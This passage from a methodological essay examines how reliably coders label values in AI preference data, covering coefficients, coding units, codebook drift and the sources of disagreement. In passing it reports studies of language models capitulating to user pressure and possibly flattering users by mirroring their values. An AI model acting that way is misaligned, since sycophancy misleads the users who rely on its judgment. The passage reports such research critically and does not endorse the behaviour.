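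| Epstein and colleagues | Rating from 0 to 6 for each value in a post | 19 | 1,079 people, short training and test | Mostly posts that a model rated as expressing a value | Mean rank correlation 0.201 |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | One value per text | 10 | Twelve annotators with a guide | Texts on which two models agreed | Cohen's kappa 0.582 |
| Scharfbillig and colleagues | Values in marked passages | 19, or 10 after merging | 66 values researchers, extensive training | Texts likely to express values | Alpha 0.486, or 0.546 after merging |
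| Imamovic and colleagues | Type of evaluation in a sentence | 3 | 24 students, semester-long course | Two talks from each of eleven subject areas | Alpha −0.04 to 0.54 |

The last column can't be used to rank the studies because the 0.201 is a correlation between rankings of values within a post, while the other figures measure how much coders agreed on codes beyond chance. Epstein and colleagues' raters might have done better or worse than Kiesel and colleagues' crowdworkers on the same task.

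Kiesel and colleagues averaged alpha over the values, so a rare value counted as much as a common one, while *Value Imprint* reports a single overall alpha. The two methods can give very different results for the same labels. In the earlier example with codes for information, care and justice, overall pi was 0.82, but the separate pis for the three codes averaged 0.62.

### What could explain the gap from 0.85?

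Differences in how agreement was calculated can't explain the whole gap. In both *Value Imprint* (Obi and colleagues) and Chetvergov and colleagues' study, people chose one code per item, which makes the results easier to compare. Coders matched on about 89% of items in *Value Imprint*, while Chetvergov and colleagues' annotators matched on 62.4%. Chetvergov and colleagues' sample had equal numbers of texts for each value, which kept chance agreement down to about 10%. If their annotators had still matched on 62.4% of items with data as lopsided as *Value Imprint*'s, their kappa would have been about 0.50 and the gap would have been wider.

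Item selection doesn't explain it either. Several of the other teams looked for texts that were clear or full of values, which should have raised their agreement, while Obi and colleagues took a random sample.

Agreement probably depends more on which categories are used than on how many there are. About 68% of the items in *Value Imprint* belong to the two categories for information and knowledge, which have no direct equivalent in Schwartz's scheme. A coder can often recognize that a user wants information without interpreting any moral or personal motive.

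If the coders had agreed perfectly on these items and only 62.4% of the time on the rest, as the Russian annotators did, their alpha would still have been about 0.84. They are unlikely to have agreed perfectly, because the definitions of the two information categories overlap. But overall alpha can be high even if coders agree no better than usual on values such as empathy and justice.

Preparing together probably also helped the coders agree, since most coders in the other studies received a scheme that someone else had developed. Training alone doesn't guarantee high agreement, as the experts in Scharfbillig and colleagues' study show.

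A team could test these explanations by giving five new coders *Value Imprint*'s written codebook and the same 200 conversations, then calculating alpha separately for each category. If the new coders also reached about 0.85, the original coders' shared preparation could not be the main reason for the high figure. If they agreed on the information categories but not on the others, the high overall figure would come more from the mix of conversations than from success in coding values.

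## Is the value in the prompt, the response or the difference between responses?

Obi and colleagues labeled each user's request together with the assistant's answer, and reported an alpha of 0.85. Coders may agree about such a text simply because they agree on what the user was asking about. If five new coders matched that alpha, we could still learn little about what the preference annotators preferred.

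Content analysts distinguish three kinds of unit. The sampling unit is what the researcher selects for study, the coding unit is what receives a code, and the context unit is the surrounding text a coder may read when choosing it. With preference data, a team might sample whole comparisons, code each response separately, and let coders read the prompt as context.

Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, warns that fixed units such as book pages or 30-second stretches of a talk show seem objective but can produce meaningless data, because a cut may separate a question from its answer. Coding a response without its prompt creates the same problem. Annotators can't tell what value "Yes, go ahead" expresses unless they know what the user wanted to do.

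### Four ways to code one comparison

Suppose the two responses in the diagnosis comparison are short. Response A reads: "This must be very hard for you. Tell your father everything now, and stay with him while he takes it in." Response B, which the annotator preferred, reads: "This must be very hard for you. Before you decide, ask your father how much he wants to know about his health. If he does want to know, tell him gently and stay with him afterward."

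A single coder could reasonably assign all of these codes:

| Coding unit | What the coder looks at | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | Prompt with A | Honesty |
| Whole conversation | Prompt with B | Honesty |
| Response | A | Honesty |
| Response | B | Autonomy |
| Passage | Each marked passage in B | Care, autonomy, care |
| Contrast | What B has more of than A | Autonomy |

If whole conversations are coded, the user's question about telling the truth dominates both texts, so the annotator's choice seems unrelated to values. If each response is coded separately, the annotator's choice is coded as autonomy over honesty. If passages are coded, care is the most frequent value in response B, but response A expresses about as much care, so care doesn't distinguish the two.

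The codes differ because the same coder was answering a different question each time. A team that wants to know what users ask about can code whole conversations. To find out what a model learns from the comparison, the team needs to code the difference between the responses, because the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. If both responses express care equally, the annotator's choice contains no information about whether care is better than its absence.

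### What did *Value Imprint* code?

Obi and colleagues pooled the chosen and rejected conversations from HH-RLHF. OpenAI's WebGPT dataset has two answers to each question, and they joined the question to the first answer and ignored the second. The Alpaca data has only one output for each instruction, so they joined the two and had no comparison to code.

Their largest category in the hand-coded sample, Information Seeking, describes the user, because an assistant supplies information and rarely seeks it. The team's description of Empathy also includes users who want the assistant to empathize with them.

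Some codes contradict the response. One user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the assistant suggested changing the definition of a woman and using the word "Wombo" instead. The team filed this conversation under Civility and Tolerance, which the request concerns but the response hardly expresses. The team also noted that the response was unethical and that the dataset still listed it as chosen.

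The classifier that the team trained on these codes then labeled all the chosen and rejected texts in HH-RLHF, about 169,000 of each:

| Category | Chosen | Rejected | Difference in number of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom/Knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | About 220 more chosen |
| Information Seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | About 190 more rejected |
| Justice/Human and Animal Rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | Fewer than 20 either way |

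We would expect these shares if the codes followed the topic. Both texts in a pair start from the same prompt, so if the prompt determines the code, both get the same code and the totals match.

The format of the data makes this more likely. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) note in *SEAL*, a study of how reward models learn from the same dataset, that most of the text in each pair is identical. Many conversations have several turns, and the two versions differ only near the end. The classifier in *Value Imprint* read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. If it dropped everything after that, as such software normally does, it would have given the same code to both texts in any pair with a longer shared opening, however different their endings were.

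### Equal totals could hide real differences

The matching shares don't prove that the codes follow the topic, because very different sets of pairs can produce them. Here are two imaginary datasets of 10,000 pairs in which 1.76% of the chosen texts and 1.76% of the rejected texts carry the Justice code:

| Which texts carry the Justice code | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both chosen and rejected | 170 | 20 |
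| Only chosen | 6 | 156 |
| Only rejected | 6 | 156 |
| Neither | 9,818 | 9,668 |

In dataset 1, the Justice code depends almost entirely on topic, and annotators had only 12 chances to choose between a text with the code and one without it. In dataset 2, they had 312 chances and chose each kind of text equally often. They may not have cared about justice, or they may have wanted it for some prompts and found it preachy for others.

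Equal totals show that annotators had no overall preference for texts with the code. Small differences are harder to interpret. The Wisdom/Knowledge share is 0.13 percentage points higher among chosen texts. If 1% of pairs had the code in only one text, annotators chose the text with the code in 56.5% of those pairs, a noticeable preference. If 20% of pairs did, they chose it in 50.3%, which is almost no preference.

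A seven-by-seven table would settle this question. The rows would give the chosen text's code, the columns would give the rejected text's code, and each cell would give the number of pairs with that combination. The diagonal would show how often both texts had the same code, and the other cells would show how often text coded with one value was chosen over text coded with another. For example, readers could compare how often Justice was chosen over Information Seeking with how often the reverse happened.

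The hand-coded sample is probably of little use for this. If the team drew its 6,501 texts at random from the combined collection, only about 60 pairs would have both texts in the sample. Obi and colleagues have released the classifier's labels, which cover both texts in every pair, so someone could build the table if the pairs can still be matched up. If almost no pairs fell off the table's diagonal, that could mean either that the values really don't differ or that the classifier never processed the part of the text where they do.

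### Comparing the codes within each pair

Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo check the texts in 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they then compared the two texts in each pair and recorded whether only the chosen text had the feature, only the rejected text had it, or there was no difference.

They also estimated how much each feature changed the score from a reward model trained on the data. Their equation gives every pair its own constant, which absorbs whatever the prompt contributes to both scores. Subtracting one text's equation from the other's removes the constant:

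r(chosen) − r(rejected) = Σ β(f) × [f(chosen) − f(rejected)] + error

Here f is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and β(f) is the feature's effect on the score. A feature that both texts share cancels out. Harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than otherwise similar harmful ones, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. So some values matter within pairs in this dataset, even though the *Value Imprint* totals are nearly identical.

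This result concerns a reward model, whose rankings sometimes differed from the annotators' choices. When the reward model agreed with the annotators about a pair of texts both before and after training on the dataset, GPT-4 Turbo's labels also favored the annotators' choice 86% of the time. When the reward model disagreed with the annotators both times, the labels favored their choice 34% of the time. Revel and colleagues think the two models share an understanding of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes conflicts with the annotators' choices.

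Coders already produce many false positives when a value is rare, and coding the two responses separately and then subtracting adds more. Suppose justice distinguishes the responses in 1% of pairs, and a coder is right about 95% of responses, with independent errors. The coder will find the real difference in about 0.9% of all pairs and a false one in about 9.4%. Errors may not be independent in practice, because a coder who misreads the prompt may misjudge both responses in the same way, and then the errors cancel. Even so, it seems safer to show coders both responses and ask which one expresses more justice, if either does.

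High reliability for single texts can't rule this problem out. Imagine two coders who read both texts in 100 pairs. Each coder gives the two texts the same topic code in 90 pairs and different codes in the other 10, but no pair is in both coders' sets of 10. They disagree about one text in each of those 20 pairs and agree about every other text. Their codes then match on 180 of the 200 texts, which gives an alpha of about 0.87 with the mix of codes in *Value Imprint*. Yet there is no pair in which both coders think the annotators had a choice between different values.

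### Whose value is it?

A team that codes responses instead of conversations has to decide which values to attribute to the response. Suppose a user asks for a prayer for a sick parent and the assistant writes a devout one. One coder might record faith, because the words express it. Another might think the assistant only did what the user asked, and record helpfulness or nothing.

The rules in *Values in the Wild* favor the first coder. Huang and colleagues counted a value as the AI's if the response endorsed a user's value and helped the user achieve it, introduced a new value, or implied one by how it redirected the request or framed the options. Writing a prayer helps the user be devout, so faith would count as the AI's value.

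They were stricter with users, partly to protect privacy, and counted only values that a user stated outright. In their example, a user choosing between a nice resort and a modest campground for a reunion says the reunion should strengthen family bonds. They counted "family bonds" as a value but not "economic inclusivity", because the user only alludes to the cost.

The model that applied these rules found an average of 4.0 values per conversation for the AI and 1.48 for the user. It found no AI values in 1.4% of conversations and no user values in 54.9%. Huang and colleagues say this gap makes sense given the different rules. An auditor who compared the two columns without knowing the rules might conclude that Claude expresses far more values than its users do.

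The rule also affects how often the AI seems to share the user's values. When users expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1% of exchanges where it was supportive, but in only 1.2% of exchanges where it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues ask whether this mirroring is appropriate responsiveness or flattery. Some of the mirroring could also come from the coding, because a response that helps a user pursue authenticity can count as expressing authenticity.

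Coders have to decide how much helpfulness is enough to code, as with empathy in Arora and colleagues' study. Nearly every response is an attempt to help, but the model recorded "helpfulness" in less than a quarter of the conversations, so it must have required more than an ordinary attempt. A codebook could reserve the code for responses that do more than the user asked, or drop it.

Coding the contrast between responses avoids part of the problem. If both responses contain a prayer, both express faith and helpfulness, so the coder can concentrate on what differs, perhaps that one prayer asks for a cure and the other for acceptance. But if one response refuses to write the prayer, the responses differ in both faith and helpfulness, and the coder can't tell from the annotator's choice which one mattered. Refusals do leave coders less to infer. Huang and colleagues found that Claude stated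 its values more explicitly when it resisted or reframed what the user wanted.

### Measuring agreement on passages

Coders who mark passages can disagree about where a passage begins and ends, whether to code it, and which code to give it. Ordinary alpha measures only the last kind of disagreement, so when Scharfbillig and colleagues calculated it, they left out passages that only one annotator had marked.

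Krippendorff's unitizing alpha covers all four kinds of disagreement. Suppose two coders mark passages in the 36 words of response B:

| Passage | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sympathetic opening | Care, words 1–7 | Nothing | 14 |
| The advice to ask the father | Autonomy, words 8–22 | Autonomy, words 11–22 | 3 |
| The advice to tell him gently and stay | Care, words 29–36 | Care, words 29–36 | 0 |

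When two passages overlap, the difference is the number of words that only one coder included. If the codes differ, the words in the overlap count as well. A passage that falls entirely in text the other coder left unmarked counts for twice its length, so the seven-word opening counts for 14. Text that neither coder marked is ignored. The observed disagreement, Do, is the average difference:

Do = (14 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 5.67

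For the expected disagreement, the calculation compares each of the five marked passages with every other, regardless of who marked it and where it was. For passages of a and b words, with d = 0 if their codes match and d = 1 if they don't, it sums over all pairs of passages:

De = Σ (a² + b² + a × b × d) / Σ (a + b) = 14.03

alpha = 1 − 5.67 / 14.03 = 0.60

Wherever both coders marked a passage, they gave it the same code, so a coefficient based only on overlapping passages would show perfect agreement. The 0.60 is lower mainly because coder 2 skipped the opening. If coder 2 had marked it as care too, alpha would be 0.92, so the three-word dispute about where the advice begins matters little. If coder 2 had instead skipped the opening and coded the last passage as honesty, alpha would be 0.43. (One response is far too little for a real test, but the calculation works the same way for a long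 series of them.)

Krippendorff gives several related coefficients, and researchers need to report which one they used. In his worked example, the version above comes to 0.49, one that also counts the unmarked text comes to 0.34, and one that uses only the codes on overlapping text comes to 0.46. He withdrew an earlier version, printed in the 2013 edition of his textbook, after a French research group found that it missed some disagreements.

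Members of that group developed an alternative called gamma. *Inter Coder Agreement Measures*, by Mathet, Widlöcher and colleagues, provides free software for both gamma and unitizing alpha. Gamma first matches one coder's passages to the other's, choosing the set of matches with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for a match increases with the distance between the passages' boundaries and the difference between their codes, and a passage without a match adds a fixed penalty. The software then compares the total with the total expected from randomly placed passages, and a score of 1 again means perfect agreement.

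In the example, gamma would match the two autonomy passages with each other, match the two later care passages, and leave the opening unmatched. Under the usual formula for position, the penalty for the autonomy match is (3/27)², or about 0.01, where 3 is the gap between the starting points and 27 is the combined length. The penalty for the unmatched opening is 1. Gamma therefore penalizes slightly different boundaries even less than alpha does.

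The two measures differ more when one coder marks a long passage and the other splits it in two. Alpha compares the long passage with both halves, while gamma matches it to one half and penalizes the other as missing. Gamma suits a team that wants to count separate expressions of a value. If the team only needs to know how much of a response is about autonomy, that penalty makes little sense, and a version of alpha that measures amounts of text would be better.

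### Describing the contrast directly

Some researchers use software instead of a codebook to identify how chosen and rejected responses differ. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) derives written principles from preference pairs and uses AI annotators to test them. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method and applies it to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment.

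Their method converts each response into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one response's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to summarize these differences with 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length.

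Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from the ones its annotators express. If the two responses in every pair are equally traditional, the annotators' choices can't show whether they prefer tradition. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start a conversation about values, but the two datasets can measure different preferences. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ largely in tone and in whether they engage with subjects like abortion. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with diverse values, which differ more in content, such as whether they mention social justice.

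Features of this kind are still easy to misread. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, even though three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. One user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the planet. Without the prompt, a coder could mistake this preference for a rejection of environmental values, so the context unit has to include the prompt even when the coding unit is the difference between two responses.

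The software ignores the prompt, which may be one reason it does poorly on HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predicted annotators' choices on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.67 across five datasets, compared with 0.77 for a trained reward model. On HH-RLHF, the dataset that *Value Imprint* audited, they scored only 0.59, compared with 0.79, so they miss most of what a reward model can learn from it.

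### How did people check the descriptions?

Some Community Alignment annotators had written down why they chose a response, and the software never saw these explanations. For 5,000 pairs, Movva and colleagues asked a language model whether the annotator's explanation mentioned any of the four active features. It did for 60.4% of pairs, against 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. That is a substantial difference, though the instructions told the model to ignore direction. An annotator who loved a response's discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The test shows that the features often concern things annotators noticed, whether or not they had the stated preference. (Whether an explanation gives the real reason for a choice is a separate question.)

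Three machine learning researchers from outside the team also rated the 47 features that best predicted choices in five datasets. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. But the raters did not have to apply the feature descriptions to any responses, so this test also measured approval of the descriptions rather than agreement in applying them.

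A language model applied each description to 300 pairs, choosing the response that fitted better or marking that neither did. The correlation between its answers and the strength of the feature averaged 0.33 across all 32 features and all seven datasets. Movva and colleagues kept only the features with a statistically significant correlation, about 20 per dataset, but with 300 pairs a fairly weak correlation can be significant. They advise treating the descriptions as a starting point for reading the data.

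The same task would make a good reliability test for people. Two coders could read a description and 300 pairs, decide independently which response in each pair fits the description better, and calculate alpha from their answers. Movva and colleagues don't report such a test. They reran the software on HH-RLHF with a different random starting point and with a different way of turning text into numbers, and generally got similar features, but this is evidence only that the software's results are stable.

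People would also have to connect the descriptions to values. One feature from Community Alignment is making the answer depend on individual preferences and circumstances instead of giving a definite recommendation. Response B in the diagnosis comparison would probably score high on it. Two coders could agree about the presence of this feature in every pair and still disagree about whether it expresses autonomy, humility or a reluctance to commit.

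## What happens when the codebook changes during coding?

Halfway through a project, a team may find that its two coders keep disagreeing about responses like B in the diagnosis comparison, which suggest asking someone what they want. The obvious fix is to add a rule telling the coders which value to choose. Agreement will probably rise after that, but unless the team recodes its earlier responses, the same label will mean different things before and after the change.

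Codebook drift is a change in what a code means during coding, and it can happen without a written revision. Coders who discuss hard cases develop conventions that never reach the codebook, and even a coder working alone from an unchanged definition can gradually apply it more loosely or more strictly. Agreement can stay high throughout, because reliability coefficients compare coders with each other, not early codes with late ones.

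### A trend that isn't there

Suppose two coders label 1,000 responses and the rule changes after the first 500. In each half, 20% of the responses are plainly about autonomy, 30% about care and 30% about honesty. The other 20% respect a person's wishes, as response B does. The coders count these as care before the change and as autonomy after it. They agree on 90% of responses in each half, and their disagreements cancel out in the totals.

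| | First 500 | Last 500 | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Care | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Honesty | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Scott's pi | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Autonomy appears to double, though nothing about the responses changed. If the team coded the newest responses last, it could easily report that a newer model had learned to respect people's choices. Checking pi would not reveal the problem, since pi is above 0.800 in each half and overall.

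Shuffling the responses before coding would remove the false trend, but the overall 30% for autonomy would still be wrong under either rule, because the old rule gives 20% and the new one 40%. The problem would be worse for a developer selecting training data, because the autonomy set and the care set would each contain about 100 responses that respect someone's wishes. Two models meant to learn different values would then learn partly from the same kind of example.

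A written revision at least leaves a trace, if the team keeps its old versions. Unwritten conventions are harder to find, since the published codebook may still contain the old rule or no rule at all. (The *Value Imprint* team, for example, kept refining its codebook through discussion after its reliability test.)

### When a coder's standard shifts

If two coders' standards shift separately, they will start to disagree, and a second reliability test should catch that. But their standards may also shift the same way, which the test could miss. One possible cause of a shared shift is how often a category turns up. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people who check IDs, describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people became more likely to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification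 of blast cells*, rarity more often makes people stricter about what counts, and the direction can depend on whether they are told after each answer if it was right.

Value coders normally get no such feedback, so they may tend to apply codes more loosely. If a project moved from a dataset of mostly fairness disputes to one of mostly recipe requests, both coders might start coding milder and milder remarks as expressing justice while still agreeing with each other. This is a guess, because the experiments used dots and cells rather than texts.

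Coders also behave differently when they know someone is checking. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, trained 18 students to code the behavior of mothers and children on video until they averaged at least 70% agreement with an answer key for two days running. When training ended and the students thought they were collecting real data, their agreement with the key fell abruptly, by 16% on average, and then stayed fairly level. Telling students that the researchers would check a random fifth of their sheets made no significant difference. Another group knew which sessions the researchers would check, and did better in those sessions than just before and after. So a reliability test that coders know about, held at the end of training, probably shows them at their best.

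The surest way to detect a shift in standards is to have people judge the same material twice. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, examiners of clinical students scored the same videos 6.2% lower when they saw them late in the sequence rather than early, so the examiners' standard must have shifted.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after a longer annotation project. Agreement between annotators hardly changed, with an alpha of 0.319 before and 0.327 after, but their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged only 0.442. Agreement between annotators can therefore stay stable even when their labels change. Some of the change was probably ordinary inconsistency, and some may have been learning, since annotators can't improve without changing some labels.

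Coding does not always drift over time. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* reports minimal change over nine months of coding volleyball. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator parsed recurring phrases in medieval Latin the same way more than 99% of the time, weeks or months apart. But volleyball and Latin grammar leave less to interpretation than values do, so a value-coding team should measure its own drift. *Consistency is Key*, a systematic review by Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, found that language-processing research rarely reports whether annotators agree with themselves over time.

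### Learning the criteria by applying them

Coders sometimes have a good reason to change their standards. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners use a tool for grading a language model's output, mostly lists of names the model extracted from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the output, but only found out what their criteria were by grading it. The researchers call this "criteria drift".

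Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had a criterion that the extracted items should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an exception, but once they saw how common exceptions were, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns, which made the same criterion easier to meet. One of these two also admitted to giving bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier ones. Such grades would do well in a reliability test, but they no longer reflected what the person thought of the output.

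Shankar and colleagues think more time might not have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on which outputs people happened to see. They suggest regrading after the criteria change, as teachers do when they revise a marking scheme partway through grading.

Some later systems change their criteria on purpose. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a training method that adds criteria as new errors appear. This makes sense for correcting a model's latest mistakes, but it would invalidate an audit, which has to count the same thing throughout.

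Language models used as coders can drift too, even if nobody edits their instructions. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes rescoring a fixed set of responses at intervals and calculating drift as 1 minus the correlation between the new and original scores. The proposal still needs testing, and it misses uniform shifts in scores. If a model started scoring every response one point higher, the correlation would be 1 and the measured drift would be 0. A team that counts values should therefore compare the totals as well.

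### A rubric tightened to raise agreement

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) document a codebook revision in unusual detail in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*. They tested how two models respond when a user insists on a contested opinion without offering any new argument. If the model changed its position, three outside annotators coded the basis for the change as "capitulation" to pressure, "principled" revision for a stated reason, or a mixture. In a pilot with 30 conversations, kappa for this code was 0.52, below the minimum of 0.7 the team had set.

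The team then required annotators to quote words from the response to justify the code "principled", told them to code ambiguous cases as capitulation, and added a code for cases on the border between capitulation and a mixture. After these changes, kappa reached 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.72 for GPT-4o.

The team deserves credit for publishing the failed result and for finalizing the new rubric before coding the main sample. But it's hard to tell how much the new rules helped. They didn't address the separate code for whether the model points out a conflict between views, yet kappa for that code also rose, from 0.68 to 0.81 on the Claude conversations. Practice could explain part of both increases, and so could chance, since the later tests covered only 60 and 30 conversations.

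A default rule raises agreement even if coders understand the cases no better than before. Suppose a model revises its position 100 times, and 30 of the revisions are clearly principled, 30 are clearly capitulation and 40 are ambiguous. If two coders toss coins for the ambiguous ones, they will agree on about 80 of the 100, for a kappa of 0.60. If a rule makes them code all 40 as capitulation, they will agree on everything and kappa will be 1. Meanwhile, the share of principled revisions will fall from about 50% to 30%. (Real coders would sometimes disagree about which cases are ambiguous, so kappa would rise less.)

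Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that their tightened rubric lowers the count of principled revisions by construction. They report that 18.4% of Claude's revisions and 11.2% of GPT-4o's were principled. In one passage they call such rates upper bounds, but ambiguous revisions were coded as not principled by default, so the true rates are higher if some of those revisions were really principled. The default therefore favors one of the paper's main findings, that principled revision is rare. The comparison between the two models is safer, provided that ambiguous cases were about equally common in both.

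A team can avoid this bias by giving ambiguous cases their own code and reporting a range. In the example, the team would report that between 30% and 70% of the revisions were principled, which is less impressive than a kappa of 1 but more honest.

### Definitions adjusted to a model coder

To improve agreement between people and a language model, *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* compared their codes over several rounds and then corrected the model's definitions of Schwartz's ten values. The resulting definition of benevolence applies only when advice clearly puts the welfare of a specific close person first, and excludes general kindness, compromise and politeness. Response B would probably still qualify because it is concerned with the father's well-being, but a sympathetic opening sentence alone would not.

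Kappa between the two annotators' codes and the model's was 0.62. The team calls this substantial agreement, but it is below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667. The annotators also chose their codes for this test together, so the kappa measures the model's agreement with their consensus rather than with someone coding independently.

The human coders already agreed well when they coded separately (kappa for detecting values is 0.81 in the appendix but 0.75 in the main text). The revision was therefore less about settling what benevolence means than about getting a model to apply the definition. This is useful if the model will do the coding, but it can shift a definition toward whatever the model detects easily. The model is also instructed to leave out a value when uncertain, so its counts are likely too low, especially for values that a response implies without stating.

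### How can a team check for drift?

Many teams revise their codebook and retest agreement until it is acceptable. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) recommends this approach, typically with a threshold of at least 0.8. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), two coders compared codes after every three interviews, updated the codebook as needed and recoded the earlier interviews. They did this four times before alpha reached 0.8.

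Recoding the earlier interviews kept the codes consistent, but stopping at the first passing score makes it more likely that the coders pass by chance. Suppose their true alpha is 0.74 throughout and each test has a standard error of 0.07, about the same as in the earlier example with 100 responses. Each test has a one-in-five chance of showing an alpha of 0.8 or more, and the chance that at least one of four tests does so is 58%.

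The team should therefore fix a version of the codebook, test it on responses the coders haven't seen, and report the result, whatever it is. Krippendorff, in *intercoder agreement with atlas.ti*, is stricter and wants researchers to write the instructions without reference to the texts they will apply to, and to treat any codes that coders add as suggestions for later coding. Given what Shankar and colleagues observed, few teams could write a good value codebook without reading any responses. A sensible compromise is to develop the codebook on one sample, set that sample's codes aside, and freeze the codebook before coding another sample.

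If a team still has to revise the codebook later, it should recode the earlier material, though it may not have to reread all of it. In the worked example, the new rule affects only responses that the coders had counted as care, so they would need to reread about 250 of the first 500. The team can find these responses easily if it stores the codebook version with each code.

The team can detect changes in coding that nobody wrote down by slipping some early responses into later batches, without telling the coders, and comparing the two sets of codes. The direction of the changes is more informative than their number, because ordinary inconsistency tends to produce changes in both directions. If the coders in the worked example saw 100 of their early responses again, they would change about 20 from care to autonomy because of the new rule, and few from autonomy to care.

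A small set of repeated items can fail to show whether an annotator has started using a rare label differently. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, two annotators each judged 80 items a second time and kept 61 and 67 of their labels. One of them labeled 5.6% of recent items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was done on a different day. Only two of that annotator's 80 repeats changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which is too few to confirm or rule out a shift. For rare values, a team should choose repeats near the boundary of the code instead of drawing them all at random.

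Occasional double coding during the project also helps. In *Good role models?*, a study of parents' toothbrushing, one examiner passed a strict calibration test but later drifted when coding brushing movements. The drift became obvious when a colleague who hadn't seen those codes coded ten of the same videos.

Researchers need a second team working only from the written codebook to detect a convention that both original coders share, because double coding won't reveal it. Suppose the second team codes a sample from both halves of the worked example, as consistently as the original coders did. If the codebook contains the new rule, the second team will match about 90% of the late codes but only about 72% of the early ones. If the original coders changed the rule in conversation and left the old one in the codebook, the second team will match the early codes better than the late ones.

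## How can one tell a bad scheme from a real difference in reading?

A team can freeze its codebook, check for drift and still find that its coders disagree. An alpha of 0.5 doesn't show why. The coders may have been tired, the definitions may have overlapped, or two careful people may have read the same text differently. The team needs to know which, because better definitions would fix the overlap but might only hide a real difference in reading.

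One argument in the Touché23-ValueEval dataset favors a multi-party political system because it "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator coded it as universalism, and another as achievement and personal security. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) suggest that the first may have been thinking of equal opportunities and the second of a government that solves problems better. That would be a real difference in reading. But one annotator may also have answered hastily, or the two may have guessed differently about what the new ideas were for.

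### What each cause predicts

Disagreement has at least six possible causes, and they should lead to different results when the team changes the task or asks coders to look again. Each row of this table assumes only one cause.

| Cause | Better definitions | Several codes allowed | More context | Same coder codes again | Coder reviews a colleague's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Little change | Little change | Little change | Codes change, even on easy texts | Coder often drops their own code |
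| Overlapping or vague codes | Agreement rises | Coders often assign both overlapping codes | Little change | Coder switches between the same few codes, or keeps to a private rule | Coder sees the code as another name for the same thing |
| Forced single code | Little change, unless a rule ranks the values | Agreement rises | Little change | Coder switches between values they see in the text | Coder accepts both codes |
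| Missing context | Little change | Coders may add a code for each guess | Agreement rises | Depends on whether the coder makes the same guess | Coder accepts the code if the colleague's guess is right |
| Different but stable readings | Little change, unless the new wording excludes a reading | Little change | Little change | Same code | Coder understands the reason but keeps their own code |
| No settled reading | Little change | Lists of codes vary | Little change | Codes change on hard texts but not on easy ones | Coder is easily persuaded either way |

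No single column separates all six. A coder who has privately decided that "autonomy" covers every mention of choice will give the same codes on a second pass, and so will a coder with a different but stable reading. Better definitions would correct the first coder but might not change the second coder's codes. A stable reading could come from the coder's own values or from something else.

### Do coders agree with themselves?

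Coders will rarely agree with each other more than they agree with themselves. Suppose a coder chooses autonomy for response B in the diagnosis comparison 80% of the time and care the other 20%. If this coder codes the response twice, the two codes will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A second coder with the same leaning will also match the first 68% of the time, but one who chooses care 80% of the time and autonomy the other 20% will match the first only 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

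Self-agreement therefore sets a ceiling on agreement between coders. If coders match their own earlier codes 68% of the time and each other's codes 68% of the time, instability explains all their disagreement. If they match each other much less often than they match themselves, they also have stable differences in how they read the data.

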